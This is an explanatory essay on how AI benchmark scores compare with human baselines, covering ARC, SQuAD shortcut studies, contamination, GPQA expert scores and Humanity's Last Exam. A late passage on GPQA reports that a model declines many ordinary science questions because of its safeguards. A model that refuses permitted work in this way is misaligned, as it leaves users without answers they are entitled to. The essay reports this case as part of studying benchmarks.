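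Before Aristo's success, Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, had raised an objection that would apply even to a proper score. Davis (2014) argued in *The Limitations of Standardized Science Tests as Benchmarks for Artificial Intelligence Research* that examiners ask about things that are hard for people and skip what every student knows. A high mark therefore implies that a student has a lot of everyday knowledge the exam never tests, but it doesn't imply this for a program.

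Clark and colleagues give the example of a question about how to separate iron filings from black pepper. The answer is a magnet, but it might be different if the filings were in a bottle of water, so a robust solver needs to know something about pepper and mixtures as well as magnetism. Everyday knowledge would help here, but a program could also answer correctly by linking "iron" with "magnet". Davis's objection seems right about what a score implies, but the rise in Aristo's scores is still real.

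### A science test with a human score

OpenBookQA, one of the datasets Aristo trained on, does have a human score. For *Can a Suit of Armor Conduct Electricity?*, Mihaylov, Clark and colleagues (2018) asked crowdworkers to write questions that combine a given science fact with common knowledge. In one question, the solver must pick which of four things would let the most heat through, which requires knowing that metal conducts heat and that the steel spoon among the options is metal.

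Five other workers answered each question, and the researchers kept the question only if at least four answered correctly. This removed 2,183 of 8,140 questions. The researchers then reused the same answers to estimate human accuracy and subtracted three points as a margin for chance, which gave an estimate of 91.7% on the test set.

Reusing the answers can inflate the human score, because lucky answers help a question pass the filter. A question that only 60% of people can answer has a 34% chance of passing, and it then counts as 80% or 100% in the average. The three-point margin allows for random variation but not for this selection. However, the researchers collected five new answers to each of 100 test questions, and 91.6% were correct, which supports the human score for the questions that remained.

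Those questions were still unusually favourable to people, because the filter had removed the ones that people found hard and the writers had to revise any question that either of two simple programs got right. Some of the gap at launch therefore came from how the questions were written and filtered. The best models without outside knowledge scored 50.2%. A model that used only the answer options scored 49.6%, well above the 36–48% that RoBERTa scored from the options alone on Aristo's exams. A model given the relevant science fact and the writer's note on the common knowledge reached 76.9%.

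### Where the scores stand now

A model small enough for a phone now about matches Aristo's score on ARC. In *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026), Qwen3.5-0.8B scores 79.3% on ARC's four-option test questions with ten examples in the prompt. Aristo's combined score on the two sets is 79.5%. ARC has been public since 2018, so newer models may have been trained on some of its questions.

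Somewhat larger models score above 90%. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct scores about 94% on the Easy Set and 91–92% on the Challenge Set. In *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026), the small Gemma-4-E4B answers 90.6% of 500 Challenge questions correctly. The same paper reports only 40.4% for Qwen3-8B, while the older and slightly smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scores 88–90% in the first paper. A difference that large probably comes from how the researchers ran the test or read the answers.

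Scores can depend heavily on whether the model sees all the answer options together. Many researchers show it only the question and measure the probability it assigns to each option as a continuation. *MIRA* (2026) still uses this method for ARC, dividing each option's score by its length so that long answers aren't at a disadvantage. But some questions require comparing the options, such as which of four things lets the most heat through. Borchmann (2024), in *In Case You Missed It*, argued that this is the main reason ARC's Challenge Set looks much harder than the Easy Set. When the prompt listed all the options, Llama 3.1 70B's score on the Challenge Set rose from 64% to 93%. Aristo's models also read each option separately, but they had been trained to score the right option above the other three.

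Whether the prompt includes all the answer options can also decide whether models seem to trail people on OpenBookQA. *Think Twice* (Vollmer, 2026) lists recent small models at 40–47%, before any training to follow instructions. That is below the simple networks of 2018, which had the advantage of being trained on OpenBookQA's own questions. Borchmann found results above the human score when the prompt included all the options. This is also the fairer comparison, since the crowdworkers saw all four options.

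## Whether a model that beats the human score can read

The claim that machines read better than people, which followed the SQuAD results of January 2018, rests on a short argument:

1. A solver has to read the passages to do well on the test.
2. The model does better on the test than people.
3. Therefore, the model reads better than people.

Whether a model beats the human score depends on which people took the test. XLNet beat SQuAD's crowdworkers by 3.9 F1 points but only tied with the practised readers in the study by Miller and colleagues. Even a clear lead is evidence of reading ability only if the questions test understanding and the lead carries over to other texts. Between 2017 and 2020, several research groups checked both assumptions, mostly on models fine-tuned for a single dataset.

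### Answering without the passage

If a model can answer without seeing the passage, the test doesn't require reading it. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, trained models on corrupted versions of several datasets. In one version they paired each passage with a random question, so only the passage was useful. In another they kept the question and replaced the passage with gibberish that contained the possible answers. Scores are percentages of correct answers, except for SQuAD, which uses F1. The rows use three different models, so only scores within a row are comparable.

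| Test | Question and passage | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test, verbs | 52.5 | 55.7 | 36.0 |
| Children's Book Test, names | 74.9 | 50.6 | 40.8 |
| Who-did-What | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 |
| CNN | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 |
| SQuAD | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |

In the Children's Book Test, the solver reads 20 sentences from a story and fills a gap in the next one, choosing from ten words. When the missing word was a verb, the model did slightly better without the story. On SQuAD, by contrast, a model missing either the passage or the question scored very poorly, and Kaushik and Lipton said the dataset was designed with unusual care.

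A model needs both the passage and the question to do well on SQuAD, but it might just find the sentence that shares the most words with the question and pick a name or a date from it.

Tests of whether one sentence follows from another, such as MultiNLI, did worse on this check. Crowdworkers wrote a second sentence for each label, and many took shortcuts, such as contradicting a photo caption by writing that nobody was there or that everyone was sleeping. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple word-counting program on the second sentences alone. It got 67.0% right on a dataset called SNLI and 53.9% on MultiNLI, where always choosing the most common label gets about 35%. If the program guesses whenever it finds no clue, it finds one in about half of the SNLI pairs and 29% of the MultiNLI pairs. The same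 calculation gave 17% for Aristo's science exam.

Gururangan and colleagues then split the test questions by whether this program had got them right. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the SNLI pairs the program got right and 72.7% on those it got wrong, which shows that the model relied on the clues to some extent. But on the pairs the program got wrong, where the clues were missing or misleading, the model still scored about twice as high as guessing would, so it must also have compared the two sentences.

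### Sentences that only look like answers

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested whether SQuAD models could tell an answer from a sentence that merely resembles one. For each of 1,000 questions, they tried to add a misleading sentence to the end of the passage:

1. A program changes key words in the question. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign distribution.
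2. It picks a false answer of a suitable type, here "Central Park".
3. It turns the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Crowdworkers correct the grammar, and others throw out any sentence that is still ungrammatical or conflicts with the right answer.

A careful reader can ignore the new sentence because it is about a different company. Jia and Liang tested 16 published models and also gave each question to three crowdworkers, whose answers they combined by vote.

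| Sentence added | Average F1 of 16 models | F1 of people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4 | 92.6 |
| One at random | 46.6 | 89.2 |
| The most damaging of up to five | 36.4 | 79.5 |

The middle row is the fairest comparison: models lost 28.8 points and people lost 3.4. In the last row, the human score is the worst of up to five attempts, so it would be lower than the score from a single attempt even if the passage stayed the same. Four of the models fell from an average of 75.7 to 6.7 when a search program added ten words of tailor-made gibberish.

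The best of the 16 models had an F1 of 81.1 on the unchanged questions, ten points below the human score. The experiment shows that a model can score that close to people without reliably telling what a sentence is about. It doesn't show whether this was still true of the models that later beat the human score.

### The word-overlap shortcut

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) looked for one shortcut in models trained on MultiNLI. A model might predict that a second sentence follows from a first whenever all its words occur in the first. That prediction is correct for "The judge was paid by the actor" and "The actor paid the judge", but wrong if the first sentence is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge".

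Their test, HANS, has 30,000 sentence pairs built from templates. The shortcut gives the right answer for half of them and the wrong answer for the other half. BERT-Base scored 84% on MultiNLI. On HANS, it was right on 95–99% of the pairs where the shortcut works, depending on the type of pair, and on 4–16% of the pairs where the shortcut fails. Guessing would get 50% in both cases. When the two sentences swapped subject and object, as in "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor", BERT got none right.

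The training data favored this shortcut. Among the MultiNLI training pairs in which all the words overlap, 2,158 support the shortcut and 261 contradict it. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training set, about 8% of its size, BERT got practically every type of HANS pair right. Its MultiNLI score rose only from 84.1% to 84.4%, so the benchmark barely distinguishes this version from the original, which is almost always wrong when word overlap is misleading.

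The extra training only partly removed the underlying weakness. Another research group's test uses sentences that make comparisons, such as which of two animals is nastier. On the examples where word overlap suggests the wrong answer, BERT's accuracy rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

### Small edits that change the answer

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) used slightly edited versions of existing test questions instead of templates. Researchers, in most cases the ones who had created the datasets, made the edits by hand, usually changing the right answer. One question asks whether a statement about social divisions supports or opposes school uniforms. Changing the claim to say that schools should ban uniforms reverses the right answer.

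They made such contrast sets for ten datasets. For four of these, they also tested people on at least 100 original questions and an edited version of each. The people tested were researchers from the same project who hadn't written the edits.

| Dataset and task | Model, original | Model, edited | People, original | People, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, whether a film review is positive | 93.8 | 84.2 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
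| PERSPECTRUM, whether a statement supports a claim | 90.3 | 85.7 | 91.5 | 90.3 |
| Quoref, who or what a passage refers to | 70.5 | 55.4 | 95.2 | 88.4 |
| ROPES, applying a passage to a new situation | 47.7 | 32.5 | 76.0 | 73.0 |

A model came closest to matching people on IMDb, where BERT trailed them by half a point on the original reviews but by almost ten on the edited ones. On BoolQ, one of the SuperGLUE tasks, RoBERTa's score fell from 86.1% on the original set to 71.1% on the edited one, but Gardner and colleagues didn't test people on that task.

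They also report how often a model gets an original question and all its edited versions right, which was 77.8% for IMDb. This adds little to the separate scores, because two independent answers with accuracies of 93.8% and 84.2% would both be right 79% of the time.

Gardner and colleagues point out that such a test can show where a model fails but can't prove that it reads. Nobody can write every possible edit, so a model that passes may still fail on an edit the test left out.

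### The same test on new texts

Miller and colleagues tested SQuAD models on ordinary text instead of artificial distracting sentences, templates or hand-made edits. Of the researchers discussed here, only they compared people with a model that had already passed the human score. They made four new test sets with passages from four sources, using the original SQuAD interface, instructions and worker qualifications. They then ran more than 100 leaderboard models exactly as submitted.

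| Source of the passages | Texts | Questions | Average F1 lost by models | F1 lost by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other Wikipedia articles | 48 | 7,938 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| New York Times, 2015 | 797 | 10,065 | 3.8 | 0.1 |
| Reddit posts, January 2016 | 1,969 | 9,803 | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products | 1,909 | 9,885 | 17.4 | 3.0 |

The new Wikipedia questions were a check on overfitting. Teams had submitted models to the same hidden test for years and kept what worked, so the later models might have fitted its particular questions. Each additional F1 point on the original test went with about 0.9 points on the new questions, all the way up to the best models. With overfitting, scores on the new questions would have levelled off while scores on the original test kept rising. This counts in the models' favour, because their SQuAD scores were a reliable guide to how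 well they would do on further questions about Wikipedia.

They were a poor guide to anything less like Wikipedia:

| Reader | Original SQuAD | New Wikipedia | Amazon reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (Miller and colleagues) | 95.1 | 92.4 | 92.1 |
| XLNet | 95.1 | 92.3 | 81.7 |
| XLNET-123 | 94.9 | 92.2 | 85.7 |
| BERT-Large | 92.7 | 90.8 | 80.8 |
| AllenNLP BiDAF | 77.2 | 76.5 | 56.2 |

People did about as well on product reviews as on new Wikipedia articles. XLNet nearly matched people on the Wikipedia articles but trailed them by 10.4 points on the reviews. It may be a bad example, because it also lost almost 10 F1 points and 40 points of exact match on the New York Times questions, far more than similar models. The researchers couldn't trace this drop to unusual characters in the text. XLNET-123, a variant of XLNet, trailed people by 6.4 points on the reviews.

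If the reviews were simply harder, people's scores would have dropped more too. Differences in answer type, sentence structure and the kind of reasoning needed also explained little of the models' losses. Some models in a 2019 competition had trained on five question datasets besides SQuAD. The best of them, Delphi, beat every SQuAD-only model on the Reddit and Amazon questions but still trailed people. Many of the others did no better than the SQuAD-only models' scores would predict.

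The human readers here were the practised authors, and a typical crowdworker might have lost more than three points on new kinds of text.

### How equal scores can hide a difference

A benchmark score is an average, so it depends on the mix of questions. Suppose that a shortcut such as matching words gives the right answer to 95% of the questions on a test. One reader ignores the shortcut and gets 95% of all questions right. Another relies on it and gets 99% right where it works and 19% where it fails. The second reader also scores 95%, since 0.95 × 99 + 0.05 × 19 = 95.

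On new texts where the shortcut works for only 80% of the questions, the first reader still scores 95%, while the second scores 0.8 × 99 + 0.2 × 19 = 83%. These numbers are invented, but they show how two readers can tie on one test and be 12 points apart on another. A larger test drawn from the same source wouldn't reveal the difference, because the shortcut would work for the same share of its questions.

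A fine-tuned model's score on the original test can overstate how well it reads in general even if the model doesn't use a shortcut as crude as word overlap. It may just have learned the vocabulary and layout of Wikipedia better than those of product reviews.

### Prompted models and human shortcuts

Most of these models picked up a dataset's quirks by training on its questions. A model that only gets a prompt can't have done so, which is a good reason not to apply the results directly to today's models.

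Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, tested over 350 models on SQuAD and 15 other question datasets, including Miller and colleagues' sets. Among models with the same SQuAD score, the prompted ones did better on the other datasets than the fully fine-tuned ones. Increasing the number of SQuAD training examples from 16 to 1,024 made GPT-type models less robust. The best fine-tuned model beat the best prompted one by more than ten points on SQuAD, but the two did about equally well on the other datasets. Much of the SQuAD gain from fine-tuning was apparently specific to SQuAD.

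Early prompted models lacked the quirks of fine-tuned models, but they also scored below people. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* reports that ChatGPT scored 86.8% on BoolQ and 64.6% on WiC in early 2023, where people score 89% and 80%. The best fine-tuned systems scored 92.4% and 77.7%. A larger model still has the quirks if developers fine-tune it in the old way. *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (2023) cites a study in which GPT-3, after fine-tuning on MultiNLI, did about as well on HANS as the much smaller RoBERTa.

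People take shortcuts too. Some readers of the sentence "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic" say afterwards that Jerry played the violin. McCoy and colleagues gave HANS pairs to crowdworkers, who got 76% right, and to three linguists, who got 97%. The crowdworkers' score would have been lower if the researchers hadn't discarded 105 of the 200 participants for failing simple control questions. But the crowdworkers were right on 75% of the pairs where relying on word overlap gives the right answer and 77% of those where it misleads, so their mistakes probably came from haste, not from this shortcut.

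### Whether better models are steadier

Another reply is that the weakness goes away as models improve. Miller and colleagues' results partly fit this, because each additional F1 point on SQuAD went with about 1.4 points on the Amazon reviews. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) make the case for newer models in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*. They gave nine models 100 questions from each of six datasets, including BoolQ and GPQA. They asked each question in 24 ways, varying the wording, the examples in the prompt, the random noise and the model's sampling settings, and counted a model as robust on a question if all 24 answers agreed. Average accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in robustness.

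Some of this relationship is automatic, since a model that is nearly always right nearly always gives consistent answers. The researchers therefore calculated how often the answers would agree if each version were an independent draw. With 96% accuracy, all 24 versions would be answered correctly only 0.96²⁴ = 38% of the time. On IMDb film reviews, where accuracy was 95–97%, the models gave consistent answers on 81–94% of questions. That is far above the baseline, but the baseline is easy to exceed because some questions are easy in every version and others are hard in every version.

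Models with similar accuracy can differ in how consistently they answer. Two versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss scored one point apart on BoolQ, but the larger gave consistent answers to 78% of the questions and the smaller to 56%.

The bigger problem is that a model can be consistent without understanding the text. A model that relies on word overlap can give the same wrong answer 24 times, because changing the spacing or the sampling settings doesn't affect which words overlap. Contrast sets instead test whether a model changes its answer when the meaning changes. The study by Ashury-Tahan and colleagues therefore supports the claim that stronger models are less affected by superficial changes, but provides little evidence about whether they have stopped using shortcuts. It also includes no closed models.

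### Test questions in the training data

A prompted model's pre-training data may still have included the benchmark. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several routes, including copies of the test files on the web, blog posts that discuss the questions, and collections of practice questions for later training stages. Developers filter out exact copies, but rewordings are much harder to catch.

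In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3 for items that pose the same task as a test question in different words. They found at least one for every problem in the programming test MBPP and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, another programming test. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these rewordings.

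Training Olmo 3 on rewordings of half the questions in MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories, raised its accuracy by about 20 points on that half and by just as much on the half it hadn't seen. When the rewordings were mixed into other training text at a realistic rate of four items in 10,000, accuracy on the unseen half still rose by 10 to 11 points. Accuracy didn't rise on a related test of detective puzzles, but this is weak evidence that the gain doesn't carry over to other tests, because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the puzzles.

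This undermines the argument that prompted models can't have learned a dataset's quirks, because a model can learn them from scattered rewordings without anyone fine-tuning it on the benchmark. It is less clear how often this happens on reading tests. The high rates of duplication are for programming tests, and Spiesberger and colleagues found no natural duplicates of MuSR. The 10-point gain therefore shows how much contamination could raise MuSR scores, but it isn't evidence that published scores have been inflated.

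Deliberate contamination can also raise scores a lot. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a small model gained an average of 10.8 points across six mathematics and science tests after training on three copies of the test questions. But training on 1.2 million clean examples raised the average by 18.7 points, so a large gain alone isn't evidence of cheating.

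### Reworded questions

If a model has memorised the wording of a benchmark, its score should fall when researchers reword the questions. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reworded six multiple-choice tests, including ARC and GPQA. Paraphrasing lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by only 0.4 points, but GPT-5's by 5.7. Typos, odd spacing and similar noise lowered their scores by 6.5 and 9.3 points respectively. Each figure is the loss from the most harmful change of its type, averaged over the tests.

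GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its losses may be larger than in normal use. When Claude Opus 4.5 reasoned step by step, its average loss from three kinds of word-level noise shrank only slightly, from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

Claude's result is good evidence that its scores don't depend on the exact wording. It doesn't rule out the kind of contamination that Spiesberger and colleagues studied, since a model trained on rewordings should handle a new one well. Romanou and colleagues see their results as evidence that larger models don't simply outgrow their sensitivity to wording. Still, rewording and noise accounted for roughly half of the variation in most open models' results, and for a smaller share, though more than a quarter, in the commercial models' results. The stronger models do seem less sensitive to wording, but still affected by it.

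*LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) reports that two smaller models, with seven billion parameters each, also lost accuracy on paraphrased ARC questions. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that paraphrasing lowered scores significantly but left the ranking of models fairly stable. The stable ranking is reassuring for anyone choosing between models, but it doesn't help with the comparison to people, because the published human score stays the same when the models' scores fall. Romanou and colleagues checked that their changes preserved the meaning, but they didn't measure how many points people would lose to the same typos.

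### The conclusion that survives

A model that beats the human score matched the answer key more often than the people tested did, under the conditions of the test. If its lead is larger than the margin of error and the test questions weren't in its training data, it should also do well on new questions written in the same way from the same kind of text. Results on Miller and colleagues' Wikipedia questions support this for SQuAD. This is an achievement, since a model that finds answers in encyclopedia articles is useful even if it can't handle product reviews.

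Researchers could conclude that a model reads better than people only if it still outscored them on several kinds of new text and on test items edited to change the answer. XLNet didn't stay ahead on new text. That isn't evidence against the leading models of 2026, which are far stronger and learn differently, but their scores on the old tests can't show whether they read better than people.

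## Expert scores on graduate-level science tests

Crowdworkers are a reasonable comparison group on a reading test, because nearly every adult can read, but their score on a test of organic chemistry or contract law mostly shows that they haven't studied the subject. This problem arose with the test now known as MMLU, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). Its 15,908 four-option questions cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and medicine, and students collected them from practice exams and other free online sources. Mechanical Turk workers answered 34.5% of the questions correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

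GPT-3 scored 43.9%, so a model had beaten these workers before the test was public, but its scores in several subjects were close to chance. The researchers measured models against experts rather than untrained people, whose scores were the less interesting comparison.

### MMLU's estimated expert

Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert accuracy at about 89.8% without having a panel of experts take the test. Where questions came from an existing exam, they used the 95th-percentile score on that exam, which is around 87% for the US medical licensing exam. Where they had no such data, they made what they call an educated guess.

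The 89.8% is therefore the score of an imaginary person in the top 5% of candidates in medicine, law, physics and dozens of other subjects at once. It is also a high standard within each subject, since most people who become doctors score below the 95th percentile.

Models eventually scored close enough to the expert estimate for the guesswork in it to affect the comparison. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) lists 88.0% for GPT-4o, 90.8% for o1 and 92.3% for o1-preview. All three trail the hypothetical expert if the estimate is three points too low, and all three are ahead if it is two points too high.

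### How GPQA's creators built the test

GPQA, the test in biology, physics and chemistry, came out in November 2023, and its creators did have specialists answer the questions. Each question went through five steps:

1. A specialist wrote a question.
2. A second specialist in the same field answered it and commented on it.
3. The writer revised the question.
4. Another specialist in the field answered the revised version.
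5. Three skilled people from outside the field tried it, with free use of the web.

The specialists earned almost $100 an hour on average, more than ten times what SQuAD's crowdworkers earned. The whole test cost about $120,000. The non-experts scored only 34%, even though they could earn large bonuses for correct answers and spent over 35 minutes per question on average.

The specialists' job in steps 2 and 4 was to check the questions. If specialists independently arrive at the writer's answer, the question probably has one right answer. The human score is a by-product of this check, which explains much of the confusion about that score.

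### Four expert scores for one test

At least four figures for expert accuracy on GPQA are in circulation:

| Expert score | Who answered | Which questions |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | The specialists who checked the questions | All questions collected |
| 74% | The same people, with some mistakes excused | All questions collected |
| 81.3% | The same people | The 198 questions of the Diamond subset |
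| Just under 70% | Experts with PhDs, recruited by OpenAI in 2024 | The Diamond subset |

The 74% comes from a second look at the 35% of answers on which the checkers disagreed with the writers. GPQA reports that in a quarter of these cases, the checker explained how they had gone wrong. Excusing those mistakes adds 0.25 × 35, or about 9 points, to the 65%. The result estimates the share of questions with an answer that specialists accept, so like RACE's 94.5%, it is closer to a ceiling than to a human score.

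Developers normally test models on the Diamond subset. It includes questions that most of the non-experts got wrong and that either both checkers answered correctly, or one did and the other made a clear mistake. The benchmark directory LabIndex gives the checkers' accuracy on this subset as 81.3%, but their answers helped decide which questions were in it.

OpenAI's experts had no part in selecting the Diamond questions, so their score is the best measure of human performance on Diamond. OpenAI announced that its model o1 had beaten them, and Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1* reproduces a news report that puts their score at just under 70%. In the announcement, OpenAI didn't say how many experts took part, how long they had or whether they could look things up, so nobody could repeat the measurement from it.

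Writers often attribute these figures to the wrong set of questions. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists 65% and 34% as the expert and non-expert scores on Diamond, although both describe the full collection. The 34% can't be right for Diamond, because non-experts could score at most 33.3% there if at least two of three had to miss each question.

OpenAI's *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) compares GPT-4's 39% on GPQA in November 2023 with an expert baseline of 70%, a gap of 31 points. But that baseline dates only from September 2024. The expert figure available when GPQA came out was 65%, which makes the gap 26 points.

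### How selection moves a human score

As with OpenBookQA, selecting questions that people answered correctly raises their score because it makes the test easier and keeps their lucky guesses.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a specialist has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly in one half of a collection and a 40% chance in the other half, for an average of 65%. Two such specialists answer every question, and the researchers keep only the questions that both got right. That leaves 81% of the easier half and 16% of the harder half, so easier questions now make up 84% of the test. The two specialists score 100% because of how the questions were chosen, while a third specialist of equal ability would score 82%. Of the 35-point rise, 17 points come from the test becoming easier, which would help anyone, and 18 come from luck that a new group wouldn't share.

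The checkers scored about 16 points higher on GPQA Diamond than on the full GPQA collection, while OpenAI's new experts scored only about 5 points above the original 65%. Most of the checkers' gain was probably due to this kind of luck, though the two groups may also have differed in skill or working conditions.

*Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a test of tasks that people should find easy, documents the effect unusually well. Four people worked on each of 315 candidate tasks with pen and paper, and 80.3% of their answers were correct. The creators then dropped every task that fewer than three of the four had solved, which left 251 tasks and raised the same people's accuracy to 90.8%. A later cut to 136 tasks left that accuracy unchanged. The first cut guaranteed a reported human score of at least 75%, however hard people had found the candidate tasks.

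Selecting questions that people got wrong lowers their scores, as on LongBench v2. If GPQA's non-experts had guessed every answer, they would have scored 25% on the full collection. On questions that at most one of three guessers got right, they would have averaged only 16.7%, purely because of how the questions were selected. Diamond's selection rule therefore widens the gap between experts and non-experts by raising expert scores and lowering non-expert scores.

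### Model scores on GPQA

| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | GPT-4 | 39% |
| September 2024 | o1 | 77.3% |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 85.7% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 92% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 96.0% |

The scores from o1 onwards are for Diamond. OpenAI attributes o1's result to its step-by-step reasoning, which the model learned through reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error. GPT-4o, which doesn't reason this way, scored 50.6% in the same comparison.

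o1 was the first model to beat OpenAI's experts, but it scored below the checkers' 81.3%. Its lead over the experts was between seven and eight points. With 198 questions, the 95% interval around a score of 70% is 6.4 points either way, and o1's own score is uncertain too, so the lead was less secure than the announcement made it sound. OpenAI did caution that the result doesn't make o1 more capable than a PhD in all respects, only better at some problems that a PhD would be expected to solve.

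The best later models are clearly ahead, scoring about 26 points above OpenAI's experts and almost 15 points above the checkers, even though selection favored the checkers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 96.0% for that model, 95.3% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 93.7% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), an independent leaderboard, had Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in first place on 1 September with 95.45%, or 189 of the 198 questions.

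The research group Epoch AI reran leading models on this test and found no significant differences from the developers' own figures. It measured 84.5% for GPT-5, for example, while OpenAI reported 85.7%.

How testers treat refusals makes a bigger difference. Claude Fable 5 declines to answer many science questions because of Anthropic's safeguards. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that it scored 93.18% when an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the questions it had refused. When refusals counted as errors, the score fell to 55.56%, below every commonly cited expert score. The higher score reflects what a customer gets from the two models together. Although the lower score is a poor measure of what Claude Fable 5 knows, it tests that model alone under the rule that applied to people, who had to answer.

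### Humanity's Last Exam

By 2024 the best models scored around 90% on MMLU, and a much harder test was already in preparation. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe this test, Humanity's Last Exam, in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. The exam has 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects. Nearly 1,000 contributors from 50 countries wrote the questions. About 41% are on mathematics, and three quarters require a short written answer instead of multiple choice. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500.

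Contributors first had to test each question on several leading models. A question with a written answer could go forward only if every model got it wrong. For a multiple-choice question, one model could answer correctly, to allow for a lucky guess. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and the models failed on about 13,000 of them. Reviewers with graduate degrees then helped refine the questions, and the organisers and expert reviewers chose the final set.

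At least one model had therefore answered correctly in roughly four out of five attempts. Some attempts were probably new versions of earlier ones, so this isn't a score that anyone would report, but it shows how much the filter removed. The creators themselves write that the low scores at launch are "partially by design". Most of the models they tested at launch had also served as filters:

| Model | Part of the filter | Score |
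|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6% |
| o1 | Yes | 8.0% |
| DeepSeek R1, text questions only | No | 8.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, released later | No | 21.6% |
| GPT-5, released later | No | 25.3% |

The first four models were used to filter the questions, so they would have scored close to zero if they always gave the same answer to the same question. Their scores mostly reflect chance variation between attempts. DeepSeek R1's launch score is the most informative because the model had no part in the filtering and still got less than a tenth of the questions right. This suggests the questions were hard for models of the time. But models tend to fail on the same questions, so filtering with four of them also lowers the scores of others.

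Center for AI Safety and colleagues conclude that there is a marked gap between models and "the expert human frontier", but they report no human score. *ReThinker* (2026), which presents a system for answering such questions, puts the average accuracy of human experts above 90%, and Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* puts it at around 90% for experts in their own fields. Neither names a study in which experts took the test. These figures are also hard to reconcile with the creators' own audit, in which experts disputed 15.4% of the answers.

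Measuring a real human score would be difficult because researchers would need specialists in more than a hundred subjects, and for the narrowest questions, few people besides the contributor may be qualified. One question asks for a translation of an inscription in Palmyrene, an ancient script. Another asks how many pairs of tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Some answers come from the contributor's own laboratory experience and are hard to find in the literature.

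Model scores have risen a great deal. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had the highest score in February 2026, at 48.4%. Claude Fable 5 later reached 53%, despite refusing to answer 9% of the questions. In September 2026, OpenAI listed 65.0% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 57.2% for GPT-6 Astra, but both models could use tools, so the rise from 53% to 65% isn't all due to a better model. The 25-point gap between 65% and 90% is uncertain because the 90% figure was not measured.

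Scores from late 2026 may not be comparable with earlier ones, because in October Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the exam in its overall index with HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions.

### FrontierScience

OpenAI released FrontierScience in December 2025 because it considered most earlier science tests too easy, too reliant on multiple choice or not focused enough on science. The test has two parts, and OpenAI published 160 of its more than 700 questions:

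- The olympiad part has 100 published questions with short answers. Former medallists and coaches from international science olympiads wrote them, and they aimed for at least the difficulty of those competitions.
- The research part has 60 published tasks of the kind a scientist with a PhD might meet in the course of a project. One asks how changing certain nitrogen atoms affects the properties of a nickel compound, and how chemists make the change. A grader awards up to ten points for specific elements of the answer, and seven points count as a correct solution.

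GPT-5.2 scored 77% on the olympiad questions and 25% on the research tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored one point lower on the olympiad questions. OpenAI discarded some tasks that its internal models could solve, so it expects the test to be somewhat biased against its models. OpenAI's GPT-5 graded the answers, which may bias the scores in favor of OpenAI's models.

The 25% corresponds to 15 of 60 tasks, with a 95% interval of about 11 percentage points either way. It is the share of tasks on which the model got at least seven points, not the share of available points it earned. A model's score would rise from 0% to 100% if it got seven points on every task instead of six.

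OpenAI's announcement gives no human score for either part. The experts wrote and reviewed the questions, but we don't know how many they could have answered if someone else had written them. Judging by GPQA, the share could be well below 100%. GPT-5.2 scored 25% on the research tasks, but without a human score we can't tell whether scientists would do better, or by how much.

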